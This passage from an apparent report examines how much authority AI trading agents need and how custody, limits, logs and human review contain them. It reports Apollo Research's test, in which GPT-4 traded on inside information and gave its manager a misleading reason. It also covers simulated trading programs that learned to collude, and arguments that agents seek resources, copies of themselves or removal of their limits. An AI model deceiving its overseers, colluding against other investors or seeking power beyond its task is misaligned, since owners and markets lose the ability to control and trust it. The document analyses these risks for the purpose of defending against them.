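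The firm can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the agent reads. An agent that sees only public news, filings and prices is unlikely to receive a tip, whereas one that reads staff email might. Fewer sources also give an attacker fewer places to plant false text.

A *restricted list* covers companies the firm knows it has inside information about. If the owner sits on a company's board, for example, the compliance staff add that company to the list and the program rejects orders for its shares. The list has to block sales as well as purchases, because selling on inside knowledge of bad news is also insider trading. The ordinary list of permitted instruments, by contrast, should always let the agent sell what it already holds. If the account holds $500,000 of a company's shares when the company is added to the restricted list, the owner may be unable to sell them for weeks.

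If a company is suddenly added to the list, an agent could infer that news is coming and trade in a competitor. US courts have accepted that this can be illegal too. In 2024, a jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading because he had bought options on one drug company after learning that another was about to be taken over. The program should therefore give a vague reason when it rejects an order for a banned company's shares, even though detailed reasons are usually better, and compliance staff should consider adding close competitors to the list.

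### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading programs may also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs used *reinforcement learning*, trying different actions and repeating those that paid well.

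A program with good information makes money by trading before the price reflects that information. If every program trades heavily, the price quickly reaches the true value and their profits shrink. The programs in the simulation learned to trade less heavily, without communicating or being told to cooperate, and they earned more than they would have by competing.

The researchers found two ways this happened. When there was little random trading, the programs could tell from the price whether one of them had traded too heavily. The others learned to respond by trading heavily too, which removed the profit from breaking ranks. When there was a lot of random trading, a program might try trading heavily, lose money through bad luck and never try it again, even though it would have been profitable on average. All the programs had this flaw, so they all ended up holding back.

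Other economists had already questioned similar findings about programs that set prices for goods. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how one such program worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argued that high prices can come from programs that explore too little, which is close to the second route that Dou and colleagues describe. Other investors get worse prices whether the programs explore too little or punish each other for competing, but better exploration might fix the first problem and wouldn't fix the second.

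Most agents built on language models don't learn this way, since they don't play thousands of rounds against the same rivals, but they may not need to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

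Agents can also act alike without cooperating. According to Wang and Saxena's research review, language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together in one simulated market, and more capable models acted more alike. In a separate study of a prediction market, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. An owner who splits $10 million among ten agents that use the same model may therefore get much less diversification than ten independent agents would provide.

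The example account is too small to affect the share prices of large US companies by holding back, so its owner has little to check here. A firm that runs hundreds of agents, or a developer whose agents trade for thousands of customers, should compare how those agents trade the same shares. Only exchanges and regulators have the data to make this comparison across firms, and they will find it hard to tell agents that have learned to cooperate from agents that simply make the same forecast.

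### Surveillance and audit logs

*Trade surveillance* uses software to search orders and trades for signs of abuse, and a person usually looks into the alerts. Typical signs are purchases shortly before a takeover announcement, an account that trades with itself, and large orders that the sender cancels just after the price moves. The last can indicate *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

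The US Market Access Rule requires a broker's surveillance staff to receive reports of trades immediately after they happen. In the EU, RTS 6 requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to monitor their own orders automatically for possible manipulation. This monitoring shows the orders but not the agent's reasons for them. An agent that often cancels orders because it changes its mind may look like a spoofer, while one that trades on a tip in a busy share may look normal.

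The firm that runs the agent can fill this gap with an *audit log*, a record of how each order came about. For every decision, the log should hold the model's version and instructions, everything it read, the tools it called, the order and the program's response. Another machine should store the log so the agent cannot edit it. Advisers registered with the SEC already must keep many of their records for five years.

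The documents an agent read are better evidence of why it traded than its own explanation. In the Apollo test, GPT-4 gave its manager a plausible reason for the trade, and only the record of its messages and private reasoning showed that it had used the tip. A log can also clear the owner. If an agent buys a company's shares at 10:00 and a confidential email about the company arrives at 10:20, the log shows that the email could not have influenced the purchase.

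Someone has to read the logs, but an agent that places 50 orders a day produces about 12,500 decisions a year. The owner could have software pick out a few for a person to examine, such as purchases followed by large price rises, along with a random sample.

### Who answers for an illegal trade

Software cannot be sued or fined, so a regulator has to find a person or company responsible. That is easiest when someone told the agent to do something illegal, or gave it a tip and expected it to trade.

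Insider trading is harder to establish when nobody intended the trade. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trade is generally based on inside information if the person making it was aware of that information. If an AI agent read the tip and no employee did, it is unclear whether the firm was aware. A firm can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the investment decision didn't know the information and that the firm had reasonable policies against misuse. The defense is written for decisions made by people, and courts haven't settled how it applies to an agent.

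US law on manipulation usually depends on the trader's purpose. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trading that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about a share, even without intent. A firm whose agent learned to spoof by itself would therefore have a weaker defense in the EU if it argued that nobody meant to mislead the market. The main US antitrust law on collusion requires an agreement between competitors, and the programs in the simulation by Dou and colleagues never made one.

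Regulators can still act against a firm for weak controls. Registered advisers must have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and the SEC can enforce that rule without proving that anyone intended a particular trade. A retail customer who connects an agent at Robinhood is solely responsible for its decisions, and would have to explain a suspicious trade to the authorities without a compliance department and perhaps without a log.

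## Judging which investment tasks need more than trading rights

The agent can manage the example account with trading rights alone because the account holds only shares of large US companies, which settle against payment. Other kinds of investing also involve answering margin calls, moving coins between exchanges, voting or signing contracts. For each of these tasks, the owner has to decide whether the agent needs the extra power or someone else could hold it, and consider the drawbacks of withholding it from the agent.

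### Index tracking and borrowed shares

An index-tracking agent holds the shares in a published index in the right proportions and trades when the index changes, so it only needs to place orders. The custodian collects the dividends and credits them to the account. When a company offers shareholders a choice, such as cash or new shares in a merger, the agent can make that choice too, because the cash or shares go into the same account either way. Withholding every other power from this agent would barely limit its work.

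A long-short agent also has to borrow shares, but the broker arranges the loan and deducts the costs, so the agent never pays anyone. If the fee is 0.3 percent a year, borrowing $7.5 million of shares costs $22,500 a year, and the account would owe that no matter who placed the trades. The lender can ask for its shares back at any time. If the broker can't find replacements to borrow, it buys shares in the market for the account, and the agent then has to reduce its long positions to match.

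The broker usually holds the collateral for a short sale, but US mutual funds often leave it with their own custodian under a three-party agreement that lets the broker claim it only if the fund fails to pay. The broker can't use that collateral in its own business, so it may charge more. Copper, a British firm that holds crypto assets for institutions, says three-party arrangements in its market also have a drawback, typically leading to smaller positions and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Copper sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress this drawback.

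### Margin payments that can reach only one account

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something at a set price on a later date. A *clearing house* stands between them and guarantees both sides. It protects itself by collecting a deposit from each party and then settling gains and losses in cash every day.

Suppose the owner lets an agent hold $5 million of share-index futures, and the broker requires a $300,000 deposit. If the index falls 3 percent, the owner owes $150,000, usually by the next morning. If the cash doesn't arrive, the broker can close the position. Someone therefore has to be able to send money from the custody account at short notice when the agent's trades lose money. If the owner let the agent wire that money, trading authority would no longer be separate from custody.

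A standing instruction to the custodian avoids that. It allows payments only into the owner's futures account at one broker. Most owners need a broker to pass the money on because a clearing house deals only with its member firms, though a bank or fund that is itself a member can name the clearing house directly. The custodian takes the amount from the margin statement, which the broker sends it directly, so the agent has no part in setting it. A person has to approve anything above $500,000 a day, which is enough to cover a 10 percent fall in the index. A matching instruction at the broker lets spare cash return only to the custody account.

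The agent can still affect how much the custodian pays, because a bigger position produces bigger margin calls. The owner needs a cap on the number of contracts as well as on the payments.

In the US, the firm running the agent probably doesn't have custody under this arrangement. Under the SEC staff's *No action Letter to the IAA re Standing Letters of Authorization* (2017), custody depends on how much discretion the adviser has. Kramer Levin's *SEC No Action Letter Offers Clarity Into Custody Rule Interpretation* gives the example of an adviser with no discretion over the amount, payee or timing of transfers, which falls outside the rule. Margin payments fit this example well, because the owner picks the payee and the clearing house sets the amount and timing.

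An owner can simplify this further by keeping the cash and the futures account at affiliated firms. According to COMPLY's *SEC Issues RIA Standing Letter of Authorization Custody Guidance*, the SEC staff don't ask for a written list of the accounts in that case, as long as both firms have the account details. But the owner then depends on one banking group for both.

The main drawback is that a payment may arrive late. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to hold government bonds faced urgent calls for collateral as bond prices fell. Many held these positions through pooled funds, which had too many investors to collect cash from all of them in time. The pooled funds sold bonds instead, which pushed prices lower until the Bank of England began buying. The owner of the futures account can reduce this risk by keeping an extra $500,000 at the broker. If the broker pays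 2 percentage points less interest than the owner could earn elsewhere, that costs $10,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of a $10 million account.

### Crypto collateral that stays with the custodian

An agent that trades on several crypto exchanges often has its money on the wrong one. If Bitcoin is cheaper on one exchange than on another, the agent can buy on the first and sell on the second, but it soon runs out of dollars on the first and Bitcoin on the second. To refill both, it needs permission to withdraw as well as trade. Many exchanges let the owner limit withdrawals to a list of approved addresses, so the owner can restrict the agent to moving coins between the owner's accounts. That prevents the agent from stealing coins by withdrawing them, but the exchanges still hold all the assets, so the owner could lose them if an exchange fails, as FTX did.

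*Off-exchange settlement* keeps the coins with a custodian while the agent trades. Copper launched a service of this kind, ClearLoop, in 2020. It works roughly as follows, for an owner who wants to trade with $2.5 million on one exchange:

1. The owner deposits coins with the custodian and allocates $2.5 million of them to the exchange. The custodian locks those coins.
2. The exchange credits the owner's trading account with a matching balance, which SoftwareOne's *ClearLoop*, a product listing, calls a virtual balance. No coins have moved.
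3. The agent trades against that balance with a trade-only key.
4. Every few hours, the custodian settles the net result. If the agent has lost $40,000, the custodian sends the exchange $40,000 of the locked coins. If it has gained, the exchange owes the owner the difference, and collateral that the exchange posted with the custodian in advance stands behind the debt.

LlamaRisk's *Bybit Incident Post-Mortem* (2025) gives the settlement interval as 2, 4, 8 or 24 hours. The owner can dispute a settlement request that looks wrong. The agent could safely have the power to move allocations between named exchanges, because the coins stay with the custodian.

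The legal structure matters as much as the software, since locking a balance does little good if a bankruptcy court can seize it. According to Copper's *ClearLoop's trust and collateral structure strengthens asset security* (2023), a trust holds both the clients' assets and the exchanges' collateral, and if one side defaults, Copper can enforce the other's claims. If Copper failed, its ordinary creditors should have no claim on the trust. In March 2023 the trust did not yet cover trading on Bitfinex, one of the connected exchanges, so an owner has to check the coverage for every exchange on the list.

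The biggest test came on 21 February 2025, when thieves stole about $1.4 billion of crypto from the exchange Bybit, the largest heist in the industry's history according to S&P Global's *Digital Assets Brief* (2025). Copper's *ClearLoop performance during the Bybit incident* (2025) says the service protected more than $1.6 billion that clients had allocated to Bybit, although a long withdrawal queue at the exchange delayed settlements. One of those clients was Ethena, which issues a crypto token meant to stay worth one dollar. About 20 percent of the token's backing supported positions on Bybit. LlamaRisk puts Ethena's direct exposure at about $30 million, the profit Bybit owed it. Ethena soon reduced that exposure to zero.

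Both accounts come from interested parties, because Copper sells the service and LlamaRisk advises Ethena on risk. Bybit also stayed solvent, so nobody had to enforce the trust in court. The episode is good evidence that thieves who empty an exchange's wallet can't reach coins that a custodian holds, but weaker evidence about what happens when an exchange goes bankrupt. Ethena's *Copper Clearloop Case Study* reports that clients recovered everything within days when a smaller exchange, CoinFLEX, failed, but this is a customer's summary without details.

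Some risk stays with the owner. An agent might buy $2.5 million of Bitcoin on one exchange and sell the same amount short on another. If the second exchange fails, the short position disappears, and a 5 percent fall in Bitcoin before the agent can replace it would cost the owner $125,000. The owner also depends more heavily on the custodian and has to pay for the service. Binance (2025) said it would absorb some custody and settlement fees until 2026, which implies that clients normally pay them.

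More than one company now offers off-exchange settlement. BitGo's *Overview* describes a version in which clients allocate assets, take them back and dispute settlements. The Paypers' *Anchorage Digital, Binance launch off-exchange settlement* reports that institutions can now trade on Binance with crypto or dollars that stay at Anchorage Digital, another custodian. So, at least for institutions, the task that seemed to require withdrawal rights mostly doesn't require them.

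### Votes, data and computing

Owning a share normally brings a vote, but a short position does not. The custodian sends the ballot to the owner, so an agent can trade without handling votes. Each of the example account's largest holdings is worth $500,000, which would carry 0.001 percent of the votes in a $50 billion company, so the owner loses little by ignoring them. A pension fund that owns 1 percent of a company has enough votes to justify paying staff or a voting adviser to cast them. The owner should also prevent the agent from borrowing shares and keeping them, because someone who holds borrowed shares on the day a company determines who can vote may do so without any financial stake in the company.

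An agent that chooses shares may ask for more computing or more data, such as card-spending figures, which must be bought from suppliers. The owner can sign the contracts, set a budget of perhaps $50,000 a year and let the agent request purchases within it. Adding a new supplier then takes a day or two longer.

Computing power deserves more care than data because the agent could use it for something else, such as running copies of itself. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists extra computing resources and backup copies among the things a *misaligned* AI, one whose objectives differ from what its designers intended, might try to get. The owner should rent the machines in their own name, keep the administrator's login, and pay for a fixed capacity rather than by usage.

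### Private loans, venture stakes and activist campaigns

Lending to a private company or buying part of a start-up requires a signed contract and a payment, which the investor may have to make before receiving anything in return. The AI agent can find the deals, study the accounts and draft the terms. A person with authority then signs, and an *escrow agent* releases the cash once the signed documents arrive. An escrow agent is a neutral firm that holds the money until both sides have met their conditions. Somebody should phone the borrower on a known number to confirm the bank details, because an AI agent that can choose the payee could send the money to an accomplice.

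If a lawyer and a credit officer each spend two days reviewing a $2 million loan, at $2,000 a day each, the review costs $8,000, or 0.4 percent of the loan. Most lenders would pay for it anyway. Such deals take weeks, so two days rarely matter, though a popular start-up may close its funding round before a slow investor signs.

Software can do much of the work of reviewing a deal without any one system controlling it. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical. A lender could divide its work this way and leave the signature to a person. But private investors still have work to do after they hand over the money. A lender may have to renegotiate with a borrower in trouble, and a venture investor may take a board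 seat. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, so an AI could not hold a board seat there.

Activist investors buy a stake in a company and press its managers to change course through votes, public letters and private negotiations. Sometimes they run their own candidates for the board. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02 percent of the shares, because the largest index managers supported some of its candidates. Its influence came from persuading other shareholders, so a cap on position size would not have limited it. An agent doing this work would need to speak publicly and make deals that bind its owner. If a person does those things, the agent is left doing research, and much of the value of automating the job is lost.

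| Task | Power beyond trading | Who else can hold it | Cost of keeping it from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index tracking | None | Nobody needs to | Almost none |
| Long-short shares | Borrowing shares, posting collateral | Broker | Broker holds the collateral, or charges more if it doesn't |
| Futures | Paying margin calls | Custodian, under a standing instruction | About $10,000 a year for a $500,000 buffer |
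| Several crypto exchanges | Moving coins between exchanges | Custodian, through off-exchange settlement | Fees, and reliance on the custodian |
| Share voting | Casting votes | Owner or a voting adviser | Staff time, if the holding is large |
| Data and computing | Paying suppliers | Owner, with a fixed budget | A day or two for each new supplier |
| Private loans and venture stakes | Signing contracts, releasing cash | Owner, lawyers and an escrow agent | Perhaps 0.4 percent of a deal, and some missed deals |
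| Activist investing | Votes, public campaigns, negotiation | A human activist | Most of the job |

### The argument that capable agents seek resources

An agent might seek powers that its task doesn't require. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicted that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then win no games, and a reason to acquire more computing power, because it would play better. Nobody has to give the robot a desire for survival or wealth, because both help with almost any goal.

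Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. Carlsmith says power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. The experiment shows that training can produce this behavior without anyone asking for it, but it is weak evidence about a language model with a brokerage account, which learned in a very different way.

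An investment agent is an awkward case for this argument, because its assigned goal is already to make money. More capital, looser limits and an owner who never interrupts it would all help it earn more. Omohundro warned that a capable system will treat barriers to its goals as "problems to solve". He meant barriers inside the machine, such as an operating system that prevents a program from changing its own code. A custodian is harder to get around because it is a separate company with its own computers, but an agent could still try to talk the owner into removing it.

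The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the instrumental convergence argument skips steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The catastrophic version of the argument needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

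Thorstad also argues that language models understand human instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, and it refused. This is weak evidence of how a model will act, since it can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently under pressure. In Apollo Research's test, GPT-4 traded on inside information after reading that its firm forbade it.

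Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He considers agents with randomly chosen goals that always pick the option with the best expected result, and finds a sense in which most of them would choose more power. But he also proves that some pairs of options can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, whether $2 million in cash is worth more than enough votes to block a merger depends on what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will choose more power becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

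These arguments give an owner little reason to expect an agent with a $10 million account to plot against them, but good reason not to make a grab for power easy. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. An agent with withdrawal rights could take the owner's money with similarly little effort.

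### Measuring power by the goals within reach

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* turns the idea into mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a set of states that an agent moves between, with a *reward function* that assigns a value to each state. Each reward function stands for a different goal. The power of a state *s* is then

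POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer change. V* is the total reward an agent could collect from that state if it always chose perfectly, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

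In the simplest case, the agent chooses one of *n* final outcomes and stays there. If each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the average value of the best outcome, n / (n + 1). An agent scores 1/2 with one possible outcome, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. More options help on average, whatever the agent wants, but each extra option helps less.

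Suppose an agent could buy five things outside the account, such as renting a data center or funding a political campaign, and each costs $2 million. An agent that can withdraw all $10 million in the account can buy any combination of the five, so it can choose among 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 outcomes. An agent that can withdraw only $2 million can buy one of the five or none, so it can choose among six.

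The agent in the example account cannot buy any of the goals. It cannot send money anywhere, and the owner withdraws the capital after a $1 million loss. Even if the agent passed the full $1 million to an accomplice through bad trades, that would cover only half the price of one goal.

| Agent's authority | Outside goals it can pay for | Possible outcomes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw up to $10 million | Five | 32 | 0.97 |
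| Withdraw up to $2 million | One | 6 | 0.86 |
| Trade only, with a $1 million loss limit | None | 1 | 0.50 |

The lowest possible score here is 0.50, the average value of an outcome the agent cannot influence. The comparison depends on the price of the goals. If each cost $200,000, an agent that leaked $1 million could pay for all five. A $100 million account with the same 10 percent loss limit could leak up to $10 million. The owner should therefore compare the cost of the goals an agent could pursue with the loss limit, more than with the size of the account.

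The count also leaves out goals that an agent can reach by trading, such as pushing down the price of a small company's shares. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. But their proof covers only perfect decision-makers, and they leave extending it to trained systems for later work.

### Whether bounded trading rights are enough

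Outside managers already direct large sums without holding them. BlackRock, the largest, manages more than $10 trillion, and separate custodian banks hold most of the assets. An AI agent choosing investments would need no more access than BlackRock's portfolio managers, who usually have less than the firm itself. If return comes from picking and sizing positions, an AI could in principle do most of the valuable work in public markets without being able to spend the money on anything else, such as computers.

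BlackRock is also the best argument against relying on separate custody alone, because its influence doesn't depend on custody. Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo found in 2017 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together were the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three cast about a quarter of the votes at those companies and could reach about 40 percent within two decades. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) argued that such overlapping ownership had raised US air fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone later re-examined that finding and attributed it to the airlines' market shares, not to who owned or controlled them, so the evidence on prices is much weaker than the evidence on votes.

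Voting rights are easy to separate from trading rights. Since 2022, BlackRock has let some clients choose how their shares are voted, and an owner can withhold voting rights from an AI agent from the start. If owners then don't vote, company managers and the remaining large shareholders have more say. Market influence is harder to remove. A system directing $1 trillion could lower a company's share price by selling, so the company's managers would listen to it even if it couldn't vote. The only remedy is to limit how much money one system directs.

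Limits on individual accounts don't cap the total that agents running on the same model could lose. If 10,000 owners each gave such agents $10 million, the model would direct $100 billion. With a $1 million loss limit on each account, the agents could still leak $10 billion in total, and each owner would see only the loss in their own account. The owners would still control their own withdrawals and votes, and somebody would have to collect the leaked money through accounts that exchanges can trace. But the developer or a regulator would have to enforce any limit on the total, because no individual owner can.

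People may also stop being a real check once software moves much faster than they do. Carlsmith expects pressure toward full automation as slower humans limit what a system can do. He adds that if a person's part in a process doesn't meaningfully constrain the result, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI performs it. A trader at Citigroup clicked past hundreds of warnings at once, and an approver who receives 500 requests a day would probably do the same.

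Bounded trading rights need very few human decisions, because code checks the orders and calculates the margin payments. People decide only rarer matters, such as a higher limit, a new payee or a private loan. One agent might raise two of these a month. A firm running 5,000 agents would then face 10,000 a month, or about 500 each working day, so it would need more staff or fewer exceptions. The owner can test whether human review still works by planting a request, perhaps once a quarter, that any attentive reviewer would refuse. Requiring a day's wait and a second approver for limit increases makes it harder for a persuasive agent to rush someone into agreeing.

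Competition could weaken the limits even if they work. Gwern Branwen, a writer whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that people want a machine that makes money, not advice on which stock to buy. He says regulation and fear of disaster may slow the spread of autonomous agents, but "the pressure will always be there". Robinhood's agents gained options trading soon after launch.

The more a limit on the AI costs, the more pressure owners face to loosen it. Giving the AI withdrawal rights adds nothing to the return on listed shares, and replacing those rights for futures costs about 0.1 percent a year on the figures above. A rival who granted them would gain very little and expose the whole account. Caps on borrowing cost much more, since halving the example account's positions halves its expected profit, so owners are more likely to loosen those. The pressure to hand over custody will be strongest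 in private deals and activism, where involving a person slows the AI's work or replaces much of it.

People who manage money also face restraints that software doesn't. Carlsmith lists some that apply to humans in general, including rivals of similar ability, social and legal incentives, and ethical limits that people care about for their own sake. A manager who steals may go to prison and will probably never work in finance again, whereas an AI agent has no career to lose.

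Separating custody matters most where deterrence fails. The threat of prison didn't stop Madoff, but a custodian can refuse a transfer whether or not the manager fears punishment. Separate custody helps much less against insider trading and market manipulation, where each order can look normal and the law relies heavily on deterrence. In those cases, the penalty has to fall on a firm that can change how the AI agent works and has money and a license to lose.
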